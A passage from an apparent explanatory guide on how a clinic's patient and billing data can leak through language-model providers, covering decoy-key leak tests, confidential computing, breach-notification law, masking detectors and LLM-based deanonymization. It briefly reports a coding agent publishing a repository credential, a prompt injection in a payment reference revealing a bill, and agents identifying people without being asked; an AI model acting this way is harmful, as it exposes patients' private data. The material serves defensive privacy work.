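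Other leaks happened without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that sends each request to the reseller with the lowest price. A reseller that turned on logging could read and keep the prompts. The resellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, who tried the decoy passwords on the team's test servers one attempt at a time.

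One Chinese AI lab's systems also opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts the team sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. Large US providers also sometimes opened addresses after a request.

### How far does the evidence reach?

Putting a random key in only one prompt gives strong evidence of a leak if someone later uses the key, because nobody could guess it and it must have come from that prompt. It shows less precisely where the leak happened, because companies forward requests to one another. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that some prompts reached firms that should never have seen them. The fault may therefore lie with a company further down the chain than the one Dragos paid.

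An opened web address is weaker evidence than a stolen key. It shows that software extracted the address from the prompt and visited it, but a security scanner might do that automatically, without a person reading the prompt or the lab training on it.

The method also can't show that a provider hasn't been breached. A thief looking for diagnoses would have no use for an AWS key, and a careful one might suspect a decoy and leave it alone. The three breaches are therefore a minimum. They don't give a breach rate for the industry either, because Dragos chose which services to test and the largest theft came in short bursts.

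Dragos sells security products and incident response, so it benefits when companies worry about their suppliers. It also did not name the three breached providers. But several companies have since confirmed problems like those it described, which makes it less likely that Dragos exaggerated.

The breached companies host models for others, and the clinic may never use such a company. If it buys directly from a large developer under a business associate agreement, fewer companies handle its prompts. Dragos considers this the least exposed way to use an outside service, though a breach or a data-sharing agreement could still expose the prompts. However the results are interpreted, the cheapest reseller in a marketplace is a poor choice for health data, and it may not be willing to sign a business associate agreement.

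### How the companies replied

OpenRouter gives customers access to many providers' models through one connection. On 22 November 2026, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* that it had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the addresses through which providers offer particular models), in some cases only as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

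OpenRouter now plans to run similar decoy tests continuously and to check whether providers forward requests to third parties. The second check matters because customers had been choosing endpoints by a label that OpenRouter had not tested for forwarding. Customers can state what they want with a flag in the request, but the flag can't force the provider's software to comply.

The Chinese developer MiniMax said in a notice on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention ones, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. It had found no sign that outsiders received prompts or answers, apart from the visits to those addresses. Its explanation is plausible, but a web address can contain a patient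 number or a login code.

Together AI, an American company that hosts models, disclosed a different kind of leak in *Security event* (2026), involving a subset of prompts from June and July. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had kept samples of customers' prompts for software testing, with authorisation, in a private online repository. An AI coding agent then published a credential that unlocked the repository, and an intruder downloaded the samples, which included five decoys planted by security researchers. A customer who asked only whether the provider trained on customer data would not have learned about these samples. The clinic should ask about every purpose for which the provider keeps text, including testing and debugging.

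### The open database at 302.ai

An intermediary can also keep copies. In October 2026, the aggregator 302.ai, which resells access to many AI services, turned out to have left a database open on the internet. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, reports that it contained chat records. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, gives a slightly lower total and also mentions business documents. Both totals are counts of files rather than people or conversations, and one user may have many files.

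Zero data retention at the company running the model would not have protected these chats, because the aggregator held the copies. A zero-retention promise has to cover every company that handles the text, which may include the clinic's own software supplier.

### Running the model in-house

The clinic could avoid outside providers by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computer. This step would then involve no business associate, processor or transfer to a provider. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and that Dragos thinks that for most teams, self-hosting makes sense only for their most sensitive work. Explaining bills may be simple enough for a model that fits on such a machine. Some programs for running local models also have a cloud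 mode, which the clinic would have to keep switched off.

The clinic would also take over the provider's security work, which many organisations do badly. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the internet, only 2% of which had a login check at the web level. Mysterium has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells privacy software, and some of the endpoints may have had other protection. Still, a clinic without a full-time engineer could easily leave its own endpoint exposed.

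Attackers also target supporting software. Microsoft (2026) analysed an attack on a LiteLLM gateway, a program that passes an organisation's requests to different models. The intruder's code searched the gateway's settings for passwords, model providers' keys and database connection details. At the clinic, those details might give an intruder access to the billing database, which would be a worse loss than a month of prompts. Self-hosting suits a hospital with a security team better than it suits Dana's employer.

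### Hardware that shows what it is running

Confidential computing is meant to let a customer use someone else's machine without trusting its owner. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how it works for language models.

1. The provider publishes the source code of its service and a fingerprint of the finished program.
2. The program runs in a protected part of the machine that the provider's staff and its other software can't read.
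3. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, identifying the code that is running.
4. The customer's software compares the certificate with the published fingerprint, and sends an encrypted prompt only if they match.
5. The program decrypts the prompt inside the protected area, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

If the published code stores no prompts, the customer has technical evidence of zero retention as well as the provider's promise. This would be a real improvement over a flag in a request.

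Two incidents in November 2026 showed the limits of this protection. The thefts that Dragos uncovered included a breach of a server belonging to Phala, which sells this kind of service. Miller found that the server had been running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and thinks the protection would have stopped the attack if it had been used properly.

NEAR AI had the protection switched on, but the code running inside it had a flaw. The company had set no password on a control function of SGLang, the software that ran its models, and a second bug let outsiders reach that function. The company acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that on 8 November the intruder could have observed requests on that server, including those in confidential mode. An attestation identifies the code that is running, even if that code is vulnerable.

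Someone therefore has to examine the code, but few people have. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying these services, from 2025. Volunteers had noticed NEAR AI's missing password in August but overlooked the steps that made it exploitable. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, also missed an encryption weakness at Venice, another service. Larger companies may bring more resources to the problem, and OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

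The clinic would still need its contracts. HHS's position on encrypted PHI suggests that the provider would remain a business associate, and under the GDPR the provider would still be processing Byrne's data on the clinic's behalf. An attestation could strengthen the clinic's risk analysis, or its case that its security was appropriate under Article 32, if someone competent had checked the code and the clinic's software refused to send anything when the certificate didn't match.

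## When is a model's disclosure a reportable breach?

If the assistant or its provider discloses a patient's data, the clinic has to decide quickly whether to tell the patient, a regulator or its bank. Each set of rules has its own test, so the same disclosure can be reportable under one and not under another. None of the tests depends on whether a language model caused the disclosure.

### The tests

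Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A breach doesn't require an attacker. In the Netherlands, cyberattacks caused only 2,428 of the 39,407 breaches that organisations reported in 2025, according to the Dutch data protection authority's annual report, *AI vergroot risico's rond phishing en datalekken* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026). A controller must notify its authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It can report what it knows within the deadline and send the rest later. It must record every breach, including those it doesn't report.

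In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for notifying authorities from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notice only when the risk is likely to be high. A Dutch government letter of June 2026 (Eerste Kamer, 2026) still used the existing test, under which any risk requires notice. When writing its incident plan, the clinic should check which version is in force.

Under HIPAA, any use or disclosure of unencrypted PHI that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit is presumed to be a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data was compromised. Its assessment must consider at least four factors: what the data was and how easily it identifies someone, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has since reduced the risk. HHS has said that violations of the minimum necessary standard can also be breaches.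 If the clinic sent Byrne's whole chart to its model provider to answer a billing question, it would have to assess that disclosure too, although a low probability of compromise is easier to show when the recipient is bound by a business associate agreement.

PCI DSS leaves notice periods to the card brands. It requires the clinic to have an incident response plan that can be activated on suspicion alone and that covers notifying the brands and the acquirer. Outside HIPAA, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies its Health Breach Notification Rule to companies that offer personal health records, which are electronic records that can draw on several sources and exist mainly for the individual's own use. A chatbot into which Byrne imports her medical file would probably count as a personal health record. Under this rule, a company can cause a breach by sharing data without the user's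 authorisation, even without a hack. In 2023, the discount drug service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million for failing to report that it had shared users' health data with advertisers.

| Rules | What triggers notice | Whom to tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The authority, and the people affected if the risk is likely to be high | Authority: 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible. People: without undue delay |
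| HIPAA | A disclosure the rules don't permit, unless a low probability of compromise can be shown | Patients and HHS, plus the media if over 500 residents of one state are affected | 60 days after discovery at the latest. For fewer than 500 people, HHS accepts a report after the end of the year |
| PCI DSS | A suspected or confirmed incident | The acquirer and card brands | Each brand's own rules |
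| FTC rule | Unauthorised acquisition of unencrypted health record data outside HIPAA | Users and the FTC, and sometimes the media | 60 days after discovery at the latest. For fewer than 500 people, the FTC accepts a report after the end of the year |

If a model provider causes a leak of a clinic's patient data, the clinic still has to notify the authorities and its patients. Under the GDPR, the provider must tell the clinic without undue delay, and the European Data Protection Board treats the clinic as aware of the breach from that moment. Under HIPAA, a provider that is a business associate has up to 60 days to tell the clinic, and the clinic's own 60 days to notify patients normally start then. A patient could therefore wait four months for a letter without anyone missing the final deadlines. The clinic can shorten the wait by writing a limit of, say, 48 hours into the contract, though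 that won't help if the provider hasn't noticed the breach.

### The assistant shows one patient another's invoice

Suppose the clinic has opened its assistant to patients. A man in Boston asks about his own bill, receives Byrne's March invoice and phones to complain.

The clinic first has to find out whether the invoice is real, because a language model can make one up. If the log shows the tool fetched Byrne's record during the man's conversation, her data has leaked. If the tool fetched only his own record, the model may have invented the other charges, and the clinic has a fault to fix but probably no breach. A clinic that didn't log its tool calls would have to compare the man's screenshot with its billing records.

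If the invoice is real, the clinic has disclosed a list of Byrne's medical tests to a stranger. The clinic should notify Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because it would be hard to argue that the disclosure is unlikely to put her at risk. If the tests reveal something like a pregnancy, it should tell Byrne as well. The GDPR applies because of where Byrne is, not where the stranger is. If the assistant had instead shown Byrne the invoice of a patient in Boston, the clinic would generally have had nothing to report under the GDPR.

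The HIPAA factors also point towards notice. The invoice has her name on it, and the man owes her no duty of confidentiality. Even if he agrees to delete his screenshot, he has already read the invoice. Under the card standard, the result depends on what the tool returned. The last four digits of a card are not a PAN, but a full card number would require the clinic to start its incident plan and call its bank.

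The clinic also has to look for other victims, since a fault that mixed up two patients may have mixed up more. It can search the log for conversations in which the signed-in patient differs from the patient on the fetched record. If it finds 600 victims, it can no longer wait until after the end of the year to tell HHS.

### A researcher demonstrates a leak

Under the GDPR and HIPAA, a vulnerability alone isn't a breach. Suppose a security researcher tells the clinic that text in a payment reference made the assistant reveal a bill. If the researcher used a test account and invented charges, nobody's data reached the wrong person, but the clinic must still fix the vulnerability and add it to its risk analysis. Most published attacks on commercial assistants were demonstrations of this kind.

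If the researcher opened real patients' bills to demonstrate the flaw, that was unauthorised access, even if the motive was good. The clinic might still not have to notify anyone if the researcher reported the flaw promptly, listed the bills opened and confirmed in writing that no copies remained, but it would have to record its reasons for not notifying.

The clinic will find it harder to tell whether somebody else found the flaw earlier. The absence of known victims is strong evidence if the clinic has searched a year of logs for similar text, but very weak evidence if it has no logs. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes an IT supplier that couldn't tell which data a ransomware gang had stolen because it had kept too few logs. The supplier judged the size of the breach by what the criminals said they had taken, and some of its customers wrongly concluded that their employees' and clients'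 data was safe. The authority told the supplier to correct this. It advises organisations unsure about the type or extent of a cyberattack to assume the worst.

That advice is for attacks that have already happened, and a demonstration isn't evidence that one has. It would apply if the clinic found hostile text in the event log for old conversations whose outputs it had already deleted.

### An employee pastes records into a chatbot

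Regulators have seen far more cases of employees putting records into chatbots. Suppose Dana, a clinic employee, pastes forty patient bills into her personal chatbot account to find an error. HIPAA doesn't permit this disclosure, and its exception for employees who open the wrong record in good faith doesn't apply because the data has left the clinic. In HIPAA's four-factor risk assessment, the clinic could argue that probably no one at the chatbot company read the text and that Dana could delete the chat. The argument is weaker if her settings let the company train on her conversations. If the bills contained full card numbers, PCI DSS would also require the clinic to follow its procedure for stored card numbers found in unexpected places.

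The Dutch authority treated such uploads as data breaches in August 2024, because the chatbot company may gain access to the data without authorisation (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Caution*, 2024). In one case, an assistant at a family doctor's practice entered patients' details into a program based on ChatGPT (Dutch News, *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots*, 2024). In another, a telecoms employee entered a file of customers' addresses, according to Security Management, a trade publication. By early 2026 the authority had also warned about experimental autonomous assistants. Giving these assistants broad access to apps could lead to hijacked accounts and data breaches, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament (2026).

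Danish figures suggest that reports of such uploads are increasing. Denmark's data protection authority received at least 77 breach notifications about data shared with AI services between the start of 2024 and October 2026, and 49 of them came in 2026 (B.T., *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI*, 2026). The monthly rate in 2026 was more than four times the average for the previous two years. The figures appear to cover only public employees, and part of the rise may come from employers getting better at noticing and reporting uploads. The shared data included names, national identity numbers and health information. One employee of an after-school club had uploaded photographs of the children to ChatGPT to make funny football pictures for the World Cup.

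Most of the organisations that notified the Danish authority already had internal rules against what their employees did. In its statement of 1 December, *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (Datatilsynet, 2026), the authority concluded that such rules alone are often not enough. It will now look at whether organisations that handle a lot of personal data add technical measures where possible and check that their measures work, for example by logging employees' use of AI and doing spot checks. The authority is also concerned about approved tools into which employees may not put personal data.

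Datatilsynet had opened a case in June on the municipality of Kerteminde, which had limited general AI access on its computers to one product and forbidden staff to use it for casework or personal data. The authority stressed that instructions and bans generally don't reduce the risk enough, then closed the case without further action. A rule for employees has much the same weakness as an instruction in a system prompt. The clinic could block unapproved chatbots on its computers and give Dana an approved tool that does what she needs. Having that tool would give her less reason to photograph her screen with her phone, though she still could.

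An Australian case shows how long it can take to establish how many people an upload affected. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the New South Wales (NSW) Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT. Its ten columns and more than 12,000 rows held details of people who had applied for help with flood-prone homes, including some health information. The agency disclosed the breach more than six months later, with a first estimate of up to 3,000 people (iTnews, *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*). Forensic analysts later confirmed 2,031, according to the agency's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. The agency found no evidence that anyone else had accessed the data. It has since blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools and limited manual downloads from its core systems, which makes such a spreadsheet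 harder to create.

Under the GDPR, a six-month gap between an upload and its announcement would not in itself break the deadline, because the 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. Under HIPAA, however, the deadline runs from the day the clinic would have discovered the breach with reasonable diligence, so a clinic that never checks what its employees upload may miss the deadline before it learns of the breach.

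### Whom have regulators held responsible?

In the upload cases, regulators dealt with the employer, because it had decided to collect the data and had to keep it secure. None of the accounts mentions a fine. Providers have faced action mainly over their own consumer services.

The best-known penalty followed a March 2023 fault that showed some ChatGPT users other people's details. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) assigns only €320,000 of that to the breach, for failing to notify the authority of it. It assigns €9 million to failings in areas including transparency and the legal basis for training, and €5.68 million to OpenAI's failure to carry out an information campaign as ordered.

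The authority considered the missing notice a minor violation. The fault had potentially affected 440 Italian users. OpenAI had responded quickly and had reported the breach, but to an authority that had no jurisdiction at the time. The clinic could make a similar mistake. It has no lead authority in the EU, so notifying the Irish regulator would not cover a breach affecting a patient in Milan.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's challenge, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Irish authority had become OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Italian proceedings began, when it recognised the company's Dublin subsidiary as an EU establishment. The court held that the Italian authority should then have passed the case to Ireland, because it had not yet made a final decision.

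The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. In the commentary *Establish, Then Escape?*, data protection scholars doubt that it can, because its powers depend on an establishment that didn't exist when ChatGPT launched. Their objection is especially strong for the missing breach notice. The fault occurred on 20 March 2023, so the 72-hour deadline passed around 23 March, and OpenAI created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March. If the scholars are right, no authority may be able to penalise that omission.

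The annulled Italian decision had been the only final GDPR ruling on the launch of generative AI, and as of March 2026 the Italian authority could still appeal, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The article argues that regulators have achieved more through pressure than through fines. For example, within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training. The Irish authority has since reported a significant increase in its dealings with companies over AI and expects more cases about agents (Woollacott, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, 2026). In July 2026, Norway's authority criticised Anthropic after conversations that users had shared from Claude turned up in web searches. The authority said the company should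 have foreseen the risk but imposed no penalty (Mehammer, *Claude-samtaler ble søkbare for alle*, 2026).

In the United States, the FTC is investigating providers under its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. On 15 October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, but it has not announced any findings. A provider that promised not to keep prompts and then kept them could face a deception claim even if nobody stole the data.

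None of the penalties described here involved prompt injection. The Italian case arose from an ordinary software bug, and the Danish, Dutch and Australian cases arose from employees' own uploads. But regulators could penalise a clinic after an injection under existing rules. If planted text made the assistant send out patients' bills, the Irish authority could apply Article 32 and OCR could ask for the clinic's risk analysis.

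## How well does masking hide who a text is about?

A stolen bill would do Byrne less harm if nobody could tell it was hers. Masking software replaces her name, card number and other personal details before the text reaches the model, so anyone who stole the bill from the provider wouldn't see them. Masking can fail if the software misses a detail or if the remaining text still identifies her.

### Masking a bill, step by step

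Suppose a note on Byrne's bill reads: "Aoife Byrne, born 9 May 1986, card 4111 1111 1111 1111. Ferry captain. Video consultation on 12 March about Wilson's disease, extra blood test ordered." Dana asks why the March bill is higher than February's.

1. A detector on the clinic's own server scans the text and marks the personal details.
2. A program replaces each detail and saves the pairs in a table that stays at the clinic.
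3. The application sends the masked text to the provider. The note now begins "PERSON_1, born DATE_1, card CARD_1".
4. The model answers that PERSON_1 had an extra blood test in March.
5. The program looks up PERSON_1 in the table and shows Dana an answer about Aoife Byrne.

The last step fails if the model alters a placeholder, for example by writing "Person One", because the program then finds no match.

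The provider never receives the name, birth date or card number. This helps because thieves have copied prompts on their way into providers' systems. But the text still describes a ferry captain with Wilson's disease who had an appointment on 12 March. The disease affects roughly one person in 30,000, so Ireland would have about 180 patients, very few of whom can be ferry captains. A colleague who knows that Byrne took 12 March off would recognise her.

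Pronouns, forms of address such as "Mrs", family words such as "widow", and job titles can also reveal a person's sex, relationships and occupation, according to *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026). A detector that looks only for names and numbers leaves all of these words in the text.

### Blanks, placeholders or invented details

The simplest replacement is a blank. A blank can't be reversed, and if a message mentions Byrne and her husband, the model can't tell which blank stands for which person.

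Consistent placeholders solve both problems, since PERSON_1 is the same person throughout. But if Byrne is PERSON_1 in every conversation for a year, anyone who obtains the prompts can link her visits, so the clinic should restart the numbering for each conversation.

Realistic substitution replaces a real name, such as Aoife Byrne, with an invented one, such as Mary Walsh. The text reads naturally, and if the detector misses a real name, a thief can't easily tell it from the invented ones. A secret key can keep the substitutions consistent, and *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes an open tool for keyed de-identification of clinical notes. But the text now contains false statements. If the restoring program misses a substitute, Dana may think Mary Walsh is a real person, whereas a leftover PERSON_1 is obviously an error.

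### How detectors find personal details

Card numbers are the easiest to find, because they follow a pattern and end in a check digit. Starting from the right, a program doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds everything up. The total for a valid number is a multiple of ten. Byrne's number gives 30, and changing its last digit to 2 would give 31. Only about one random number in ten passes, so the check removes most false alarms from other numbers, such as order numbers. But it also rejects a card number that a patient has mistyped by one digit, even though that number is still worth hiding.

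Names have no check digit, so masking tools can't detect them that way. They can instead use named-entity recognition, in which a trained model labels words as people, places or organisations based on the words around them. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that Microsoft developed, combines this with pattern matching.

Newer detectors adapt language models to the task. OpenAI's Privacy Filter labels every token in one pass and is small enough to run on a laptop (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*). Large general models can also list the personal details in a text, often more accurately. But to use one on a provider's servers, the clinic would first have to send the unmasked bill there, which masking is meant to avoid.

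*Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that many systems combine methods. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested patterns combined with a language model for 13 locales whose languages have little training data. The combination scored 82% higher than fine-tuned entity recognition and 17% higher than language models alone.

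### How accurate are they?

Two numbers describe a detector. Recall is the share of real personal details that it finds, and precision is the share of its finds that really are personal details. Low recall exposes patients, while low precision strips out text the model needs. Researchers often combine the two into a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

De Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on about 1,200 synthetic English examples in which a clue, such as "this is my home landline number", came just before the personal detail. They then tested it on a similar set without clues.

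| Type of detail | Precision with clue | Recall with clue | Precision without clue | Recall without clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card and account numbers | 89.4% | 100% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Names | 91.2% | 99.4% | 78.2% | 88.5% |
| Email addresses | 97.5% | 100% | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| Phone numbers | 99.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% | 31.8% |
| Dates | 100% | 89.4% | 100% | 22.0% |
| Street and other addresses | 98.9% | 41.4% | 82.1% | 21.4% |

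When Dana pastes a spreadsheet column without its heading, the details in it lack a clue to what they are. Unusual formats also cause misses. Recall was 67.4% when examples spelled digits out as words and 63.1% when they contained odd spacing.

Results also vary by language. When clues came before the personal information, Privacy Filter's recall was 95.6% in English, 79.0% in Hindi, 78.6% in Mandarin, 71.9% in Arabic and 71.5% in Turkish. Precision ranged from 96.2% in English to 65.1% in Korean. On a separate benchmark, recall was at least 93.7% in Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) found a similar gap with a compact detector they built at Cisco. In one comparison, it caught every English example of a card, social security or tax number, but only about 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu.

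Medical text is harder to mask than the tidy examples in most tests. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran several detectors on 32 benchmarks without adapting them. On synthetic medical consultations, Privacy Filter had a recall of 81.8% and a precision of 32.4%. Its F1 was 0.46, against 0.27 for Presidio and 0.70 for GPT-4o. The precision figure is somewhat unfair because the benchmark counts only details about the person asking the question, so masking a relative's name is scored as an error. De Bourcy and colleagues found that training Privacy Filter on a tenth of the benchmark's training examples raised its F1 above 0.96, which suggests that a clinic could improve the model considerably by training it on its own labelled notes.

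Presidio does worst on the most sensitive material. In *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 25 languages, Presidio found 7% of the details in a group that includes health, religion and birth dates, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. For partial details, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, Presidio found 2% and Claude found 84%. The large models may have had an advantage because the benchmark uses generated text, which tends to state a person's religion or illness more plainly than real notes do.

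The answer keys are unreliable as well. One benchmark labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. When Hsu and Berlin relabelled that benchmark by stricter rules, their detector's measured recall for social security numbers rose from 23.7% to 92.3%, though the detector was unchanged. They wrote the rules and trained their detector on them, which favours it. In *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio found none of 23 card numbers, possibly because invented numbers often fail the check-digit test. Answer keys for clinical notes can also omit real identifiers, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), and a detector isn't penalised for missing them. The clinic would learn more from checking 200 of its own notes by hand than from any published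 score.

### How many documents still expose something?

Even a very good detector leaves many documents exposed, because each document contains several identifying details. If a detector catches 98% of details and its errors are independent, the chance that it catches all ten in a ten-detail document is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of such documents still expose at least one. Getting that share below 1% would take a recall of about 99.9%. At the 81.8% recall that Uppala measured on medical text, 87% of such documents would expose at least one detail.

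Real errors aren't independent. A detector that doesn't recognise a name may miss it in every sentence, so leaks are concentrated in fewer documents and repeatedly expose the same patients. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that detectors are more likely to miss names that are rare in the training data. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) also notes that de-identification works less well for some demographic groups. A detector trained mainly on American text might handle "Emma Brown" better than "Aoife Byrne".

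### Can someone work out who the text is about?

Even if masking software detected every name and other direct identifier, it would still leave descriptions like "the ferry captain with Wilson's disease", which could reveal who the text is about. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and sex together single out about 87% of Americans. For years, though, identifying people from such details required structured data or a skilled investigator with plenty of time.

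In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found that language models could infer personal attributes, such as where someone lives, from ordinary text, and that anonymising the text did not effectively prevent this. They did not study whether models could then find the person's name.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each person's posts and removed names, handles and web addresses. Given only this summary, an agent with web access correctly named 226 people (67%) and was right in 90% of the cases where it gave a name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

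The same team also tested the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, though nobody could fully confirm the matches.

In another experiment, the attacker had a person's LinkedIn profile and had to find that person among about 89,000 forum users. The best version of the attack found 45.1% of 987 targets with 99% of its guesses correct, while an older matching method found 0.1%. A larger pool gave only modest protection. When the researchers required 90% of guesses to be correct, the share of targets found fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Every target was in the pool, which made the task easier, and people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than most.

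Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes linked records to individuals during harmless tasks, without being asked to identify anyone. Their agents recovered 79.2% of identities from sparse Netflix film ratings, compared with 56.0% for a conventional method.

Unlike these experiments, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured what masking software adds. Wen and Li used 822 synthetic interviews based on the public details of real people, with personal names already removed. They told language models to identify each interviewee, usually with web search. The five best set-ups succeeded 47% to 48% of the time. Wen and Li then chose 143 interviews in which at least one set-up had identified the interviewee, and tried several ways of protecting them.

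| Treatment | Characters changed | Average rate of identification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking with Presidio, then rewording | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a specially trained model flagged | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

In 85.3% of the interviews masked with Presidio, at least one of the 12 set-ups still identified the person. Presidio had little to remove because the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job described alongside a project and a period of time. Adding false facts hid people better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

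These rates would greatly overstate the risk to a typical patient. A model had already matched all 143 interviews to people, and those people had described themselves online. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. A stranger searching the web for Byrne could find her job but probably not her diagnosis. The danger comes more from people who already know something about her, such as a colleague, a relative or a thief with another set of medical records.

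### Clinical records and repeated visits

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMeSA*, tested the last of these with real emergency department records. A model inside the hospital handled each case and could consult stronger models outside, which sometimes asked for more information. The imagined attacker saw every outgoing message and also held a registry of 205,504 patients. If *M*ᵢ is the set of registry patients who match everything sent about visit *i*, then the number of people who match all of a patient's *n* visits is

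*k* = |*M*₁ ∩ *M*₂ ∩ … ∩ *M*ₙ|

Each visit can only shrink that number. A hundred patients might share Byrne's age range and complaint in March and a hundred in June, but only two might appear in both groups.

| How the hospital's model asked for help | Correct answers | Visits that disclosed an added personal detail | Visits narrowed to ten or fewer people | Patients narrowed to ten or fewer across all visits |
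|---|---|---|---|---|
| With instructions to protect privacy | 56.4% | 94.3% | 48% | 92% |
| With a program rewriting each message | 52.6% | 21.2% | 1% | 8% |
| After training to disclose little | 59.2% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers had added the personal details, such as employers and home addresses, to records that contained none. Instructions failed badly because the model gave the patient's workplace in reply to a question from an outside model. Rewriting seemed safe for single visits, but less safe once the attacker linked visits. With a smaller model inside the hospital, rewriting let the attacker narrow 91% of patients to ten or fewer people.

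An attacker who holds the whole registry already knows a lot about every patient, so this is close to a worst case. Still, it shows that checking messages one at a time can miss the problem. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes a related check that a hospital can run on case summaries before releasing them. The check simulates an attacker and calculates a shortlist that contains the real patient with a chosen level of confidence. If the shortlist has only three names, the hospital can remove more detail or withhold the summary.

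### Does the model still give a good answer?

Masking every personal detail in a text can make a model's answers less useful. *PII-Bench* (2025) compared GPT-4o's answers about 200 descriptions of people, with and without masking. The answers scored 0.52 for usefulness when the software masked every personal detail, and 0.89 when it masked only the details irrelevant to the question. In the second case, 83% of the details stayed hidden.

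If the detector replaces "12 March" in Dana's question with DATE_2, the model can't tell that the blood test belongs on the March bill. Shifting every date by the same number of days preserves the gaps between visits, but it could move the test into April. A mistake could matter more in clinical use because, as *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns, faulty de-identification may change medically relevant facts. The survey also finds that researchers have no standard way to measure such losses.

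Most prompts contain far more personal detail than the model needs. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) searched for the least disclosure that would still get a useful answer. GPT-5 still gave useful answers with 85.7% of the personal details removed and another 8.6% made vaguer. The smallest model tested could do without only 19.3%. Stronger models cope better with missing details, which helps privacy because they usually run on someone else's servers.

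Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that protecting privacy need not reduce accuracy. The hospital's model gave better answers after training than when it disclosed almost everything, though part of the improvement came from training on the medical tasks. An outside model with the full record still did best, at 62.3%. The trained system also saved general lessons from earlier consultations, which let it send 15% fewer messages in a separate test.

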